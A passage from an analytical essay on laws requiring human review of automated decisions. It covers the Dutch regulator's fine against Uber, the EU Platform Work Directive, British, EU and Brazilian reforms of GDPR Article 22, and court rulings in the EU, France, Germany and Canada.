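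The Dutch regulator published its decision on 21 August 2026. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low passenger ratings, and permanently closed accounts whose ratings stayed low. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". Drivers could not work through Uber while their accounts were blocked, so the effect on them was significant. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

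Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says its policies include human review and a chance to contest suspensions. It also says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a person reviewed each case before Uber permanently closed an account for fraud, and that it never automated permanent closures for any reason.

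Part of Uber's defence could be true without helping it much. The Kraków team featured in a case about drivers whom Uber had permanently removed for fraud, while the regulator's fraud findings concern temporary suspensions. A person may well have looked at a file before the final decision, but by then the driver had already lost some income. The regulator also says that software permanently closed accounts over low ratings, which Uber denies.

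The regulator based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, put at about €44.5 billion in 2025. The GDPR's ceiling of 4 per cent would have allowed a fine of about €1.78 billion. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, PPC Land calculated that the fine was 1.85 per cent of turnover, or roughly 46 per cent of the maximum. It also noted that the published summary does not split the fine between the automated decisions and the failure to inform drivers.

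Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says that in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings. The fine works out to about €6.5 million for each of them, but that count covers one year out of several and leaves out drivers whom the software suspended temporarily. Regulators also consider a company's size, because a fine that Uber would barely notice would not deter it. Still, the number of people affected is relevant to how serious a breach was, and a court may give it more weight than the regulator did.

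Uber has appealed. On 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board, through which the EU's national regulators coordinate their work, reported in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that there was "no final judicial decision yet" and that Uber had stopped the violations. Two earlier Dutch fines involving the same group of drivers are also still in dispute, one of €10 million over information and one of €290 million over sending drivers' data to the United States. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40 per cent of all announced GDPR fines, by value, had been annulled or were under challenge. The drivers receive none of the money from the fines, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped them seek their data, told Reuters it was preparing a class action for compensation.

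### An unconditional rule for one kind of decision

The EU has adopted a stricter rule for people like these drivers. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies that organise work through apps and websites, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms. Under Article 10(5), a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account or contract of someone who works through a platform, or any other decision that does them equal harm. The rule covers self-employed people as well as employees.

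Article 10(5) has none of the three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. A platform cannot defend a machine-only suspension by arguing that automation was necessary for the contract or that the driver agreed to it in the terms of service, and the directive does not let national law authorise such suspensions. Uber's argument that suspensions were usually brief would not help, since the rule also covers temporary ones. The rule is very close to what supporters of an absolute right want, but only for a narrow class of decisions. Like Article 22, it is ordinary legislation and not a fundamental right.

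An unconditional rule is easier to defend here than for loans or job applications. Losing an account can end someone's income overnight, and the facts are often disputed. For example, a driver may have taken a detour that software flagged as needless because a road was closed. Reviewing the most serious decisions may also take little time. If a reviewer had spent two hours on each of the 126 drivers whom Uber removed for low ratings in 2021, the work would have taken 252 hours, which is less than two months for one person. There are probably far more fraud alerts, so checking each one before a suspension would take more time.

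The rule is hardest to defend in an emergency. Suppose a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver has attacked her. Software could block the account within a second, but a platform that follows the directive needs a person on duty to do it. A large company can arrange this easily, and it needs staff to answer such a report anyway. At a small platform the delay could be dangerous, and the only way to avoid it is to pay for night staff.

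The rule could also fail as Article 22 often has, if an employee approves whatever the software proposes. To prevent this, the directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing so. They must also evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. A driver must receive written reasons no later than the day a suspension takes effect, and if she asks for a review, the platform must answer within two weeks.

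Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The deadline matters to drivers because a directive binds states, not private companies. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a driver cannot rely directly on Article 10(5) against Uber. The GDPR is a regulation, so it has applied to Uber directly since it took effect.

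### Rights that people have to invoke

These cases took years, and few people would pursue one for that long over a phone contract at €10 a month. OQ complained in 2018, and five years later the CJEU gave its answer and sent her case back to the Wiesbaden court without a final result. CK won an order in 2019 that was still unenforced in 2025. The French drivers complained in 2020, and the fine followed in 2026, four years after the conduct it punished had ended.

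In a survey the Dutch regulator published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them, PPC Land reported. Even those who know about the right may not recognise when it applies, because a refusal by email looks the same whether a person or a program wrote it.

Each of these obstacles reduces the number of people who complain. For example, software might wrongly refuse 10,000 applicants. If 60 per cent of them know of the right, half of those realise that a machine decided, and one in ten of that half asks for a review, 300 people will get one. The last two proportions are invented, and the real ones could be higher or lower. But in this example, 9,700 errors would remain even if the reviewers corrected every case they saw.

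Some companies may have kept people involved in decisions because of Article 22, leaving their customers with nothing to complain about, so the small number of cases does not prove that companies break the law unnoticed. But the record suggests that regulators seldom acted forcefully on complaints of any kind. Between 2018 and 2023 the Dutch regulator imposed fines in 0.03 per cent of its data protection cases, according to figures that PPC Land attributes to the European Data Protection Board.

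Enforcement of Article 22 has increased since the SCHUFA judgment. PPC Land lists an Austrian decision of September 2025 that found automated credit indicators unlawful, and a German court order of November 2025 that required SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a court in Berlin upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes. All three cases concern credit checks, and employers and landlords have so far faced less risk of enforcement. The CJEU had already clarified the law on credit checks, which probably made it easier to enforce.

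The Dutch regulator has also tried to clarify the law before disputes arise. In March 2025 it consulted on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention. Under the draft, reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use that authority when a case calls for it. A second draft, in April 2026, dealt with explanations and how trade secrets may limit them. Such guidance leaves companies with fewer excuses, and if they follow it, it helps even people who have never heard of Article 22.

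Individual complaints still exposed practices that regulators had not uncovered by themselves. The Dutch investigation started with drivers who knew what had happened to them and found an association to speak for them. The CJEU could rule on credit scoring only because OQ persisted after the commissioner rejected her complaint. Individual rights seem to work best for exposing a practice, and much less well as the main protection for everyone it affects. Because Article 22 is a prohibition, a regulator that learns of a practice from 171 drivers can act for all the other drivers affected.

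European data protection regulators plan a joint action on recruitment in 2027. Recruitment is a good choice because a rejected applicant usually has no colleagues to compare notes with, no union to take up her case, and good reason to move on to the next vacancy. A regulator can inspect an employer's software without waiting for her to complain. It is less certain that enough regulators have the staff to do this. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board warned the European Commission that growing numbers of complaints, partly driven by AI, were already stretching regulators' resources.

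## Britain, Brussels and Brazil: three attempts to loosen the rule

As courts and regulators were learning to enforce Article 22, legislators began to loosen it. Britain replaced its version of the article in February 2026, and the EU has been debating changes to the original since the European Commission proposed them in November 2025. Brazil, whose data protection law borrows a good deal from the GDPR, had dropped its requirement for a human reviewer by 2019.

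Suppose a self-employed electrician applies online to insure her van. The insurer's software finds two accidents on her record and refuses her within seconds. One accident happened to another woman with the same name. In the other, a lorry hit the electrician's van while it was parked. She can't legally drive without insurance, so she loses work, and a court would probably consider the refusal's effect on her significant.

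Under the GDPR as it stands, the insurer would most likely rely on the exception for contracts, which applies only when automation is necessary. An underwriter could read the electrician's application in twenty minutes, so the insurer can't be sure the exception applies. The British and EU reforms both try to remove this doubt.

### Britain: no exception needed

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. In 2021 a taskforce of Conservative MPs chaired by Iain Duncan Smith recommended abolishing Article 22. The government consulted on the idea, met strong opposition and decided to rewrite the article instead. Its bills never became law, but the Labour government elected in 2024 revived the plan, and Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. On 5 February 2026 four new articles, 22A to 22D, replaced Article 22.

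A company may now make significant machine-only decisions on almost any legal ground for processing personal data, including its own legitimate interests. But Article 22C requires it to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The electrician's insurer therefore no longer has to argue that automation is necessary. The electrician can ask for an underwriter, who should remove the other woman's accident and can take into account that the van was parked. She would have had much the same remedy under the old law if the insurer had relied on the contract exception. The duty to inform her about the decision may be a small improvement, because Article 22(3) of the GDPR does not list it among the minimum safeguards, although other articles require companies to disclose that they use automated decisions. But she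 can no longer argue that the insurer should never have left the decision to software.

Stricter rules remain for sensitive data. If the insurer had used her medical history, Article 22B would prohibit a solely automated refusal unless she had explicitly consented, or unless the decision met a test of substantial public interest and was either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 already lists insurance among the purposes that can meet this test for health data, so the restriction may limit life insurers less than its wording suggests.

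The Act only partly defines "meaningful human involvement". Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it had no such involvement, and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. If an underwriter sees only a risk score of 83 and a recommendation to refuse, the decision comes almost entirely from profiling, and the underwriter's click probably does not count as meaningful involvement. The CJEU was worried about the same kind of reliance in the SCHUFA case, but that judgment does not bind British courts because it came after Brexit.

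Article 22D lets the government issue regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement and which effects count as significant. The Act itself does not list the authority, information or time that a reviewer needs. A minister could use the regulations to say that routine approval does not count as meaningful involvement, but could also use them to declare that a ten-second look at a fraud alert is enough. Everyone whose case got that look would then lose the safeguards.

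Ministers argued that the old article was confusing and that companies avoided useful automation for fear of breaking it. They estimated that the whole Act would add about £10 billion to the economy over ten years. The Act also covers digital identity checks and a map of underground pipes and cables, so the figure is a poor measure of the value of automated decisions.

Campaign groups such as the Open Rights Group and the Public Law Project objected that the reform moves the burden from the company to the individual. Previously, a company had to find a justification before automating a decision. Now the person it refuses has to challenge the result, and may not have the time or knowledge to do so. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones was among those who wanted stronger protection in the Act itself, including on what human involvement means.

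The European Commission did not think the change serious enough to stop personal data flowing to Britain. In December 2025 it renewed its finding that British law as a whole protects such data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. A month earlier, it had proposed loosening Article 22 itself.

### Brussels: the right comes back, the relaxation stays

The Commission's proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The package's changes to the AI Act have gone through separately. The Commission maintains that the package simplifies the rules without weakening protection.

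The Commission's version turns the right in Article 22 into a list of permitted cases. A significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

Logically, this permits the same decisions as before, since "no, unless" and "yes, but only if" are equivalent when the conditions are the same. The Commission's wording would even have confirmed the CJEU's ruling in the SCHUFA case that nobody has to invoke the article. The change matters more in doubtful cases like the electrician's, because EU judges generally read exceptions to a right narrowly and would have less reason to do so with a list of things a company may do.

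The Commission also changed one of the conditions, adding that a decision can be necessary for a contract whether or not a human could make it instead. The underwriter's twenty minutes would then no longer count against the insurer. This addition would help companies far more than the new sentence structure.

In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the EDPS issued a joint opinion asking lawmakers to keep the prohibition in principle. The CJEU derived the prohibition from the existing wording, so if lawmakers replaced that wording, companies could argue that the court's reading no longer applied.

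The Council of the EU seemed to agree. On 20 February its presidency circulated the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the first compromise. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) listed the "architecture of Article 22" among the parts of the GDPR that the Council no longer seemed to want to change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* went further and described the proposal to weaken Article 22 as "no longer present".

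That second description does not fit the text the presidency put to ambassadors in June. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) restores the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions. But recital 38 appears to keep the Commission's point about contracts. Under that recital, the fact that a human could also make the decision "does not prevent the controller" from automating it.

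The word "necessary" would still limit which software an insurer may use, though it would hardly limit whether the insurer may use software at all. Under the same recital, a company that can choose between several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one. An insurer could therefore still break the rule by tracking the electrician's phone when her claims record would work just as well.

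*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026), which favours reform, complained that what was left of several of the Commission's ideas had largely moved into regulators' guidance and recitals, which are not binding. This may make little difference for Article 22, because "necessary" is vague and the regulators' stricter reading of it is only guidance. A judge who had to choose between that guidance and a recital adopted by the legislature would probably follow the recital. If the final law also puts the point in the article itself, the judge will have to follow it.

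Member states took another four months to agree. Germany and seven others asked for more time in June, according to the trade association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, and ambassadors failed to adopt a compromise on 7 October. They agreed on a 179-page negotiating mandate, document 14756/26, on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

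The late bargaining seems to have been about other matters. Rijo describes changes to the protection of trade secrets and a new report on burdens for small companies, while Rudl focuses on cookies and AI training. White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* does not mention automated decisions. The October mandate therefore probably treats Article 22 as the June text did. The electrician's position would depend on whether one sentence of recital 38 survived.

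Two other parts of the package affect people in her position. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests for access to personal data if people abused the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber drivers used such requests to fight the closure of their accounts, and a company could have cited the employment dispute as a reason to refuse. The Council's June text appears to allow refusal only when the company can show abusive intent, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation. Both versions also exempt some small businesses from having to tell customers how they use personal data, but the exemption doesn't cover businesses that make automated decisions under Article 22.

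The European Parliament has no position yet, and it may be stricter than the Council. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* reported on a draft that would strengthen privacy protection and drop some measures meant to ease compliance. The joint draft report that two parliamentary committees published on 25 June largely kept the civil liberties committee's earlier safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

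The two members in charge of the file disagree about its purpose. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, quotes the social democrat Marina Kaljurand as refusing any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) wants real deregulation. They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Rijo reports that the privacy group noyb counted 248 EPP amendments that it thought would weaken privacy. The EPP is itself divided, and the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that this had led to a pause in Parliament's negotiations.

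Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and talks with the Council can begin only after that. EU leaders had wanted agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026. Commissioner Michael McGrath blamed member states for weakening the Commission's proposed simplification of the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *Michael McGrath criticises EU27's lack of ambition on simplification*. Until the institutions agree, Article 22 applies in its original form.

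### Brazil: a review without a reviewer

Brazil's General Data Protection Law of August 2018 allowed solely automated decisions, but Article 20 gave people the right to have a human being (a "natural person") review any that affected their interests. This right was broader than the European rule in one respect, because the effect did not have to be legal or significant.

Brazil dropped the requirement for a human reviewer before the law took effect. In December 2018, days before he left office, President Michel Temer issued a provisional measure, a decree that has immediate force but lapses unless Congress turns it into law. The measure deleted the words "by a natural person" and left the rest of the right in place.

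When Congress converted the measure into law in 2019, it tried to reverse this by adding a paragraph that required a natural person to carry out the review. It left the details to the data protection authority, which was to consider the nature and size of the organisation and the volume of data it processed. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph in July. He argued that human review would make the business plans of many companies, particularly start-ups, unworkable, and that it would interfere with the analysis of credit risk, which would reduce the supply of credit and affect inflation and monetary policy. Congress did not override the veto.

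Congress had written a rule that depended on context. The authority could have relaxed the duty of human review for a start-up with four employees and kept it for a bank with ten million customers. The president rejected the rule as if it were unconditional, assuming that every automated decision would be open to human review.

Article 20 still entitles people to a review, so a Brazilian insurer could not ignore the electrician. If she asked, it would also have to give her clear information about its criteria and procedures, except for trade secrets. If it withheld information on that ground, the authority could audit the software for discrimination. But the insurer could carry out the review by correcting her record and running the same program again.

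How much this helps her depends on why the software refused her. If it refuses anyone with two accidents, removing the other woman's accident leaves her with one, and the second run accepts her. If it refuses anyone with even one accident, the second run refuses her again, and nobody learns that the van was parked. A program can review a decision well when the mistake is in the data it already uses, but it will repeat the mistake if the form has no field for the relevant fact.

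The insurer could use a different program to review the decision, perhaps a language model that reads the electrician's letter, looks at the photographs and recommends accepting her. This might work better than a tired underwriter. However, Article 20 does not require a company to use anything better than the original program, and a company that wants to save money has little reason to do so.

Brazilian courts have given the right some substance. In 2024 the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most questions of federal law, heard the case of a driver whom a ride-hailing platform had removed. It accepted that drivers can use Article 20 to seek a review, and that the platform must tell them its reasons and let them respond. A platform may suspend a driver immediately for a sufficiently serious act if he can defend himself afterwards. The ruling does not expressly require human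 reviewers, but it may push companies towards them, because a company can hardly consider a driver's defence by running the original program again.

In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill that included a right to human review for people affected by high-risk systems. This right takes account of the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

The 2019 law that ended up without a right to human review also forbids private health plans from using health data to select risks when they take on customers. A health plan therefore may not reject a woman because she once had cancer, whether a program or a person makes the decision. This protects her better than a right to human review would, because a reviewer could read her medical history carefully and still turn her down.

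### Cost

The British and Brazilian governments both defended their changes partly on cost, but the changes relieved companies of very different expenses. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 applications a year and its software flags 8,000 for refusal. If an underwriter spends twenty minutes on each of those, the work takes about 2,670 hours. At £30 an hour, that costs £80,000, or 87p for each of the 92,000 policies the insurer sells. If applicants have to ask for a review and 5 per cent of those refused do so, the underwriter reads 400 files and the cost falls to £4,000.

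The British reform can save this insurer up to £76,000 a year, a useful but small sum for a company of this size, because it no longer has to worry that an underwriter must review each refusal before it goes out. Brazil's veto saves at most the remaining £4,000. These figures are invented, and a lender that refuses most applicants for very small loans would face much higher costs per loan made. But review on request is cheap when few people request it, so it seems unlikely that it would have made many business models unworkable.

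Bolsonaro's concern about credit risk is more serious. Reviewers who overrule a good model out of sympathy will approve some loans that go unpaid, and other borrowers will pay for these through higher interest rates. But a right to human review does not require reviewers to be generous. The bank can train them, let them overrule the model only on specified grounds, and track whether the loans they approve are repaid.

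### Legal certainty

Companies can fairly complain that regulators disagree about when automation is "necessary" under the existing Article 22. The Council's recital 38 would clearly settle part of that question. Britain's reform removes the question for all decisions that don't involve sensitive data.

Neither reform settles the harder question of how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. In Britain the answer has become less settled in some ways, because companies can't rely on CJEU rulings as binding law and ministers can change the test by regulation. An insurer with customers in Dublin and Belfast now has to comply with both systems.

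Lawmakers can also make a rule certain more easily by allowing no exceptions, as the EU's Platform Work Directive does for account suspensions. Legal certainty is a good reason to replace a vague rule with a clear one, but the clear rule could be stricter or more lenient than the old one.

### Whether safeguards can replace a prohibition

Reformers make an underrated argument that a prohibition gives a company that wants to automate a reason to put an employee in front of the screen, call the decision human and offer the applicant nothing. If the law permits automation, the company can tell the applicant that the decision was automated and give her a proper review afterwards. The electrician may be better off with an openly automated refusal and an underwriter she can reach than with an underwriter who approved the refusal without reading it.

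Companies still have an incentive to pretend that a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, because Britain's safeguards apply only to solely automated ones. The temptation is probably weaker than it was, since the safeguards cost little. A legislature could remove it by applying the safeguards to any decision that software substantially influences, as the Council of Europe's abandoned draft on human review would have done. The EU's consumer credit directive already does something similar for loans.

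The opponents' strongest point is that people in Britain who never ask for a review now have no grounds to complain about the automation itself, because the insurer offered them everything Article 22C requires. They might have a claim that their data were inaccurate or that the insurer treated them unfairly, but they would first have to discover the problem.

The regulator can enforce the prohibition on behalf of such people, as the Dutch fine against Uber showed. Under the British rules in force since February 2026, Uber could argue that the same automatic suspensions were lawful if it informed the drivers, let them respond and gave them access to a human who could lift the suspension. A driver would lose income while waiting for that person's decision. Britain has no equivalent of the Platform Work Directive, so the regulator would have to show that the safeguards were inadequate.

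The fear that automation becomes the default is therefore justified in Britain, at least in law. It is less justified in the EU, where the Council would still require a company to name one of three grounds. But nearly all decisions by insurers, lenders and employers concern contracts, and recital 38 would make the contract ground so easy to meet that the practical difference from Britain could be small for them. Little would change for public authorities, because they usually rely on a law that authorises the automation.

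Opponents also fear that review will become a formality. Brazil has come closest to this, since a company there may use the program that made the mistake to conduct the review. The British and EU texts rule that out by requiring human intervention, but neither requires the company to reveal how often its reviewers change a result. If an insurer had to report each year that its underwriters had reviewed 400 refusals and reversed three, the regulator would know to examine its reviews. Parliament could add such a duty in Britain at little cost.

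A legislature can also allow automated decisions depending on their outcome. Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act permits them for claims under an insurance contract if the insurer grants the request in full. A customer who is paid within seconds has little reason to want a human to review the decision. Applied to the electrician's insurer, this approach would let software accept the 92,000 good risks and send the 8,000 proposed refusals to an underwriter, at 87p a policy. If the underwriter opened her file, the electrician would then have had a chance to explain about the lorry before the insurer refused her.

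## Government decisions: where courts and statutes require a human

A public authority rarely needs a contract or anyone's consent to automate a decision, because Article 22 also allows automated decisions that are authorised by statute. People's protection against automated government decisions therefore depends mostly on the limits that judges and legislatures set on such statutes. The EU's highest court set some of those limits in cases about screening air passengers.

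### How passenger screening works

When someone books a flight, the airline stores her name, route, contact details, method of payment and luggage in a passenger name record (PNR). A 2016 EU directive lets the authorities process these records to fight terrorism and serious crime, as Kuşkonmaz explains in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*. Airlines send the records to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software looks for the passenger in databases of people the police are seeking, and compares her booking with preset criteria that are meant to find people the police don't yet know about. A criterion for drug couriers might be a one-way ticket on a certain route, bought in cash the day before, with no checked luggage.

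False matches are common partly because nobody has verified the booking data. A man who shares a fugitive's name may match the fugitive's entry, and a woman rushing to a funeral may book exactly as a courier would. False matches are also common because very few passengers are criminals. Suppose 100 of a million passengers are involved in serious crime. If the software flags 90 of them and wrongly flags only one in 2,000 of the other passengers, it produces about 590 matches, and about 500 of those are innocent people.

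These figures are invented, but the real ones look similar. The CJEU noted in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) that when staff checked the people flagged in 2018 and 2019, they found at least five out of six to be false matches. That figure relies on the staff's conclusions, so it would also count a real courier whom a reviewer wrongly cleared. The software can still be useful with this many false matches, since staff can check 590 people much more easily than a million.

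### Why the court required human review

In 2014 the EU and Canada signed an agreement on sharing passenger records. The European Parliament asked the CJEU whether the agreement was compatible with EU law, and the court answered in *Opinion of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 26 July 2017* (2017), usually called Opinion 1/15.

The judges first found that transferring and analysing every passenger's booking data interferes with the rights to private life and data protection in Articles 7 and 8 of the EU Charter. Both are qualified rights, so the interference could still be lawful if it was proportionate. The judges accepted public security as a sufficient aim. They also accepted that Canada could receive all passengers' data, because the purpose was to identify risks from people not already under suspicion.

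But the agreement could interfere with privacy only as far as strictly necessary. Software that applied preset models to unverified data was bound to make mistakes, and a mistake could lead to a search or worse. The judges therefore required the models to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory. They also required "individual re-examination by non-automated means" of any match before the authorities acted against the passenger (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2017). They found the agreement incompatible with the Charter on other grounds, including the agreement's rules on sensitive data.

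In this reasoning, human review is a condition for an intrusion on privacy to be proportionate, not a free-standing right to have a person decide. Software alone assesses most passengers, and no one has to check the bookings it clears. A person must review a booking only when the software reports a match, a requirement the court justified by the software's margin of error. If matches were almost never wrong, that justification would be much weaker.

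The requirement seems to follow from the Charter, and not only from the agreement, wherever the state uses automated processing to screen large numbers of people. Article 15 of the agreement already ruled out basing decisions that seriously harmed a passenger on automated processing alone. But in 2020 the court imposed the same requirement on the automated analysis of phone and internet traffic data, in a case that the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net had brought against French surveillance law.

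In *Ligue des droits humains*, a Belgian human rights association challenged the law that put the 2016 directive into effect in Belgium. The directive already required staff to review every match, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* notes. The judges upheld the directive by reading it narrowly. For example, a member state may apply the system to all flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat.

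They also made the review more demanding. Staff need clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in serious crime, and for detecting discrimination by the software. The unit must document its reviews so that others can check them. If a reviewer and the software disagree, the police must prefer the reviewer's conclusion. A passenger must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the program work to decide whether to go to court, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria to her at that stage.

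Some of these duties would still make sense if the software became far more accurate. A passenger who suspects it flagged her because of her ethnic origin needs someone who can find out why. This is a reason to require explanations and records, but it supports human review only as long as the software can't reliably provide them itself.

### The ban on self-learning systems

The 2016 directive allows comparison with "pre-determined" criteria. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes the court's conclusion that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review". For example, if reviewers often confirmed matches for passengers who paid in cash, such a system might give cash payments more weight the next day. Nobody could defend that change, because no official had decided that cash should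 count for more.

The judges added that because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to find out why a program had produced a match. Reviewers would then have little basis for checking the match, and the passenger could lose her right to an effective remedy in court.

Many machine-learning systems do not change while they are in use, because engineers train a model on past cases, test it, release it and later replace it with a new version. If officials examine each version, the model's criteria arguably don't change without human review. The model could still fail the legal test because it is opaque, since a test report may show that it works without showing why it picked out one traveller. The judgment does not settle how well officials must understand a model before their approval counts as a review.

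### The French Constitutional Council: a machine may decide first

Passenger screening produces alerts for staff to check, but in 2018 the French parliament passed a law that let public authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged it, arguing that officials would give up their duty to assess each person's situation and that self-learning algorithms could apply rules the authorities did not know.

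The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law. The Constitutional Council reasoned that software could only apply rules and criteria that the authority had set in advance, so the authority had not handed over its powers. The law also came with conditions:

- The decision must disclose that an algorithm made it, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main features on request.
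- If secrecy rules prevent that explanation, the authority may not decide by algorithm alone.
- The software may not process sensitive data, such as information on health, religion or political opinions.
- The person can appeal to the authority, which must then reach its decision without relying exclusively on the algorithm.

The authority must also keep control of the algorithm so that it can explain in detail how it applied the algorithm to the person concerned. That wording matches an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, whose supporters wanted to stop officials from using algorithms, such as deep learning, that they no longer controlled and could not explain. The Council separately barred authorities from basing a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without their control and approval. A deep-learning model that officials approve once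 a year might therefore pass the Council's test on self-revision and still fail the duty to explain.

On this reading, the French constitution does not entitle anyone to have a human make the initial decision. A person becomes involved only on appeal, and unlike in Brazil, the appeal can't simply go back to the same program.

### Germany: no machine where the official has a choice

In Germany, whether an authority may fully automate a decision depends partly on how much freedom the law gives the official. Section 35a of the administrative procedure act, in force since January 2017, allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (Federal Ministry of Justice, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*).

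Discretion is the freedom to choose what to do. For example, an inspector who finds mice in a restaurant may be free to close it, fine the owner or issue a warning. A margin of assessment is the freedom to judge whether a legal condition is met, such as whether a trainee teacher's lesson was good enough to pass. Courts largely respect the examiner's verdict in such cases. A clerk has neither when a by-law gives every resident of a street a parking permit for €60, because the clerk only has to check the address.

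The idea is that a person loses nothing through automation if an official would have had to reach the same result. Huq made a similar argument, on the condition that the software has the facts right, which it may not. German law partly addresses this problem by requiring authorities that use automated systems to consider relevant facts that the person concerned provides and the automated process would have missed.

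Section 35a has not changed so far in 2025 or 2026. The *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) of 3 July 2026 amended the procedure act for the first time in two years, but it covered matters such as electronic documents and early public participation. Further changes may follow. The *Modernisierungsagenda für Staat und Verwaltung (Bund)* (Bundesregierung, 2025), which the government sent to parliament in October 2025, includes a legal basis for fully automated administrative decisions, according to the digital industry association Bitkom. That could mean just more statutes giving the permission section 35a requires, or it could mean relaxing the condition on discretion.

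### Canada: a human decision above a certain score

Canada requires more human involvement in systems with a greater likely impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, binds most federal departments and sorts systems into four impact levels. Systems at Levels I and II, with little or moderate impact, may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, humans must intervene at specified points and make the final decision.

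The directive is an internal government rule, so it doesn't by itself give an applicant a right to a human decision. But it covers systems that only assist an officer, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having someone sign the result, which is a common way around Article 22.

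The level comes from a questionnaire that the department fills in and publishes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, explains the scoring. The 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and Level III begins at 51 per cent, or about 87 points. Questions on impact, including effects on rights, health and income and whether the decision can be reversed, are worth up to 52 points, and questions about data up to 55.

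Severity alone therefore can't take a system to Level III. A system with the worst answers on impact and none of the other risks would score 31 per cent and land in Level II, where no human is required. Good safeguards can also lower the level. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for reducing risk, it deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. A system with 98 points, or 58 per cent, would drop to about 83 points, or 49 per cent, and would no longer need a human to make the final decision. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one, so a department can get a lower risk score by not knowing the answer.

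The scoring has some merit, because messy data and algorithms that nobody can explain make mistakes more likely, and a careful department is probably safer than a careless one. But a consultation plan and a privacy assessment do not make a deportation easier to reverse. It would be better to require a human decision for certain impacts, whatever the total score.

The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's summary, *Progress on AI in government*, mentions more transparency, stronger accountability of senior officials and better testing. It does not mention any relaxation of the human role. A November 2024 draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, still required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It added that, for decisions at those levels, people must review the system's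 output for accuracy and appropriateness and be able to override it. Departments would also have to record overrides and use the records to find problems.

### A tax assessment

Suppose an office worker files her income tax return online. Software compares it with the wages her employer reported, calculates the tax and sends her a bill for €640.

The EU passenger rulings would probably not require anyone to look at the bill first. She supplied much of the data herself, and the calculation follows fixed rules and involves no guess about what sort of person she is. The answer could change if the tax office used software to predict who was cheating. That would be much more like passenger screening, because it would use preset models that flag many honest people. An official should then review each match before the office imposes a penalty.

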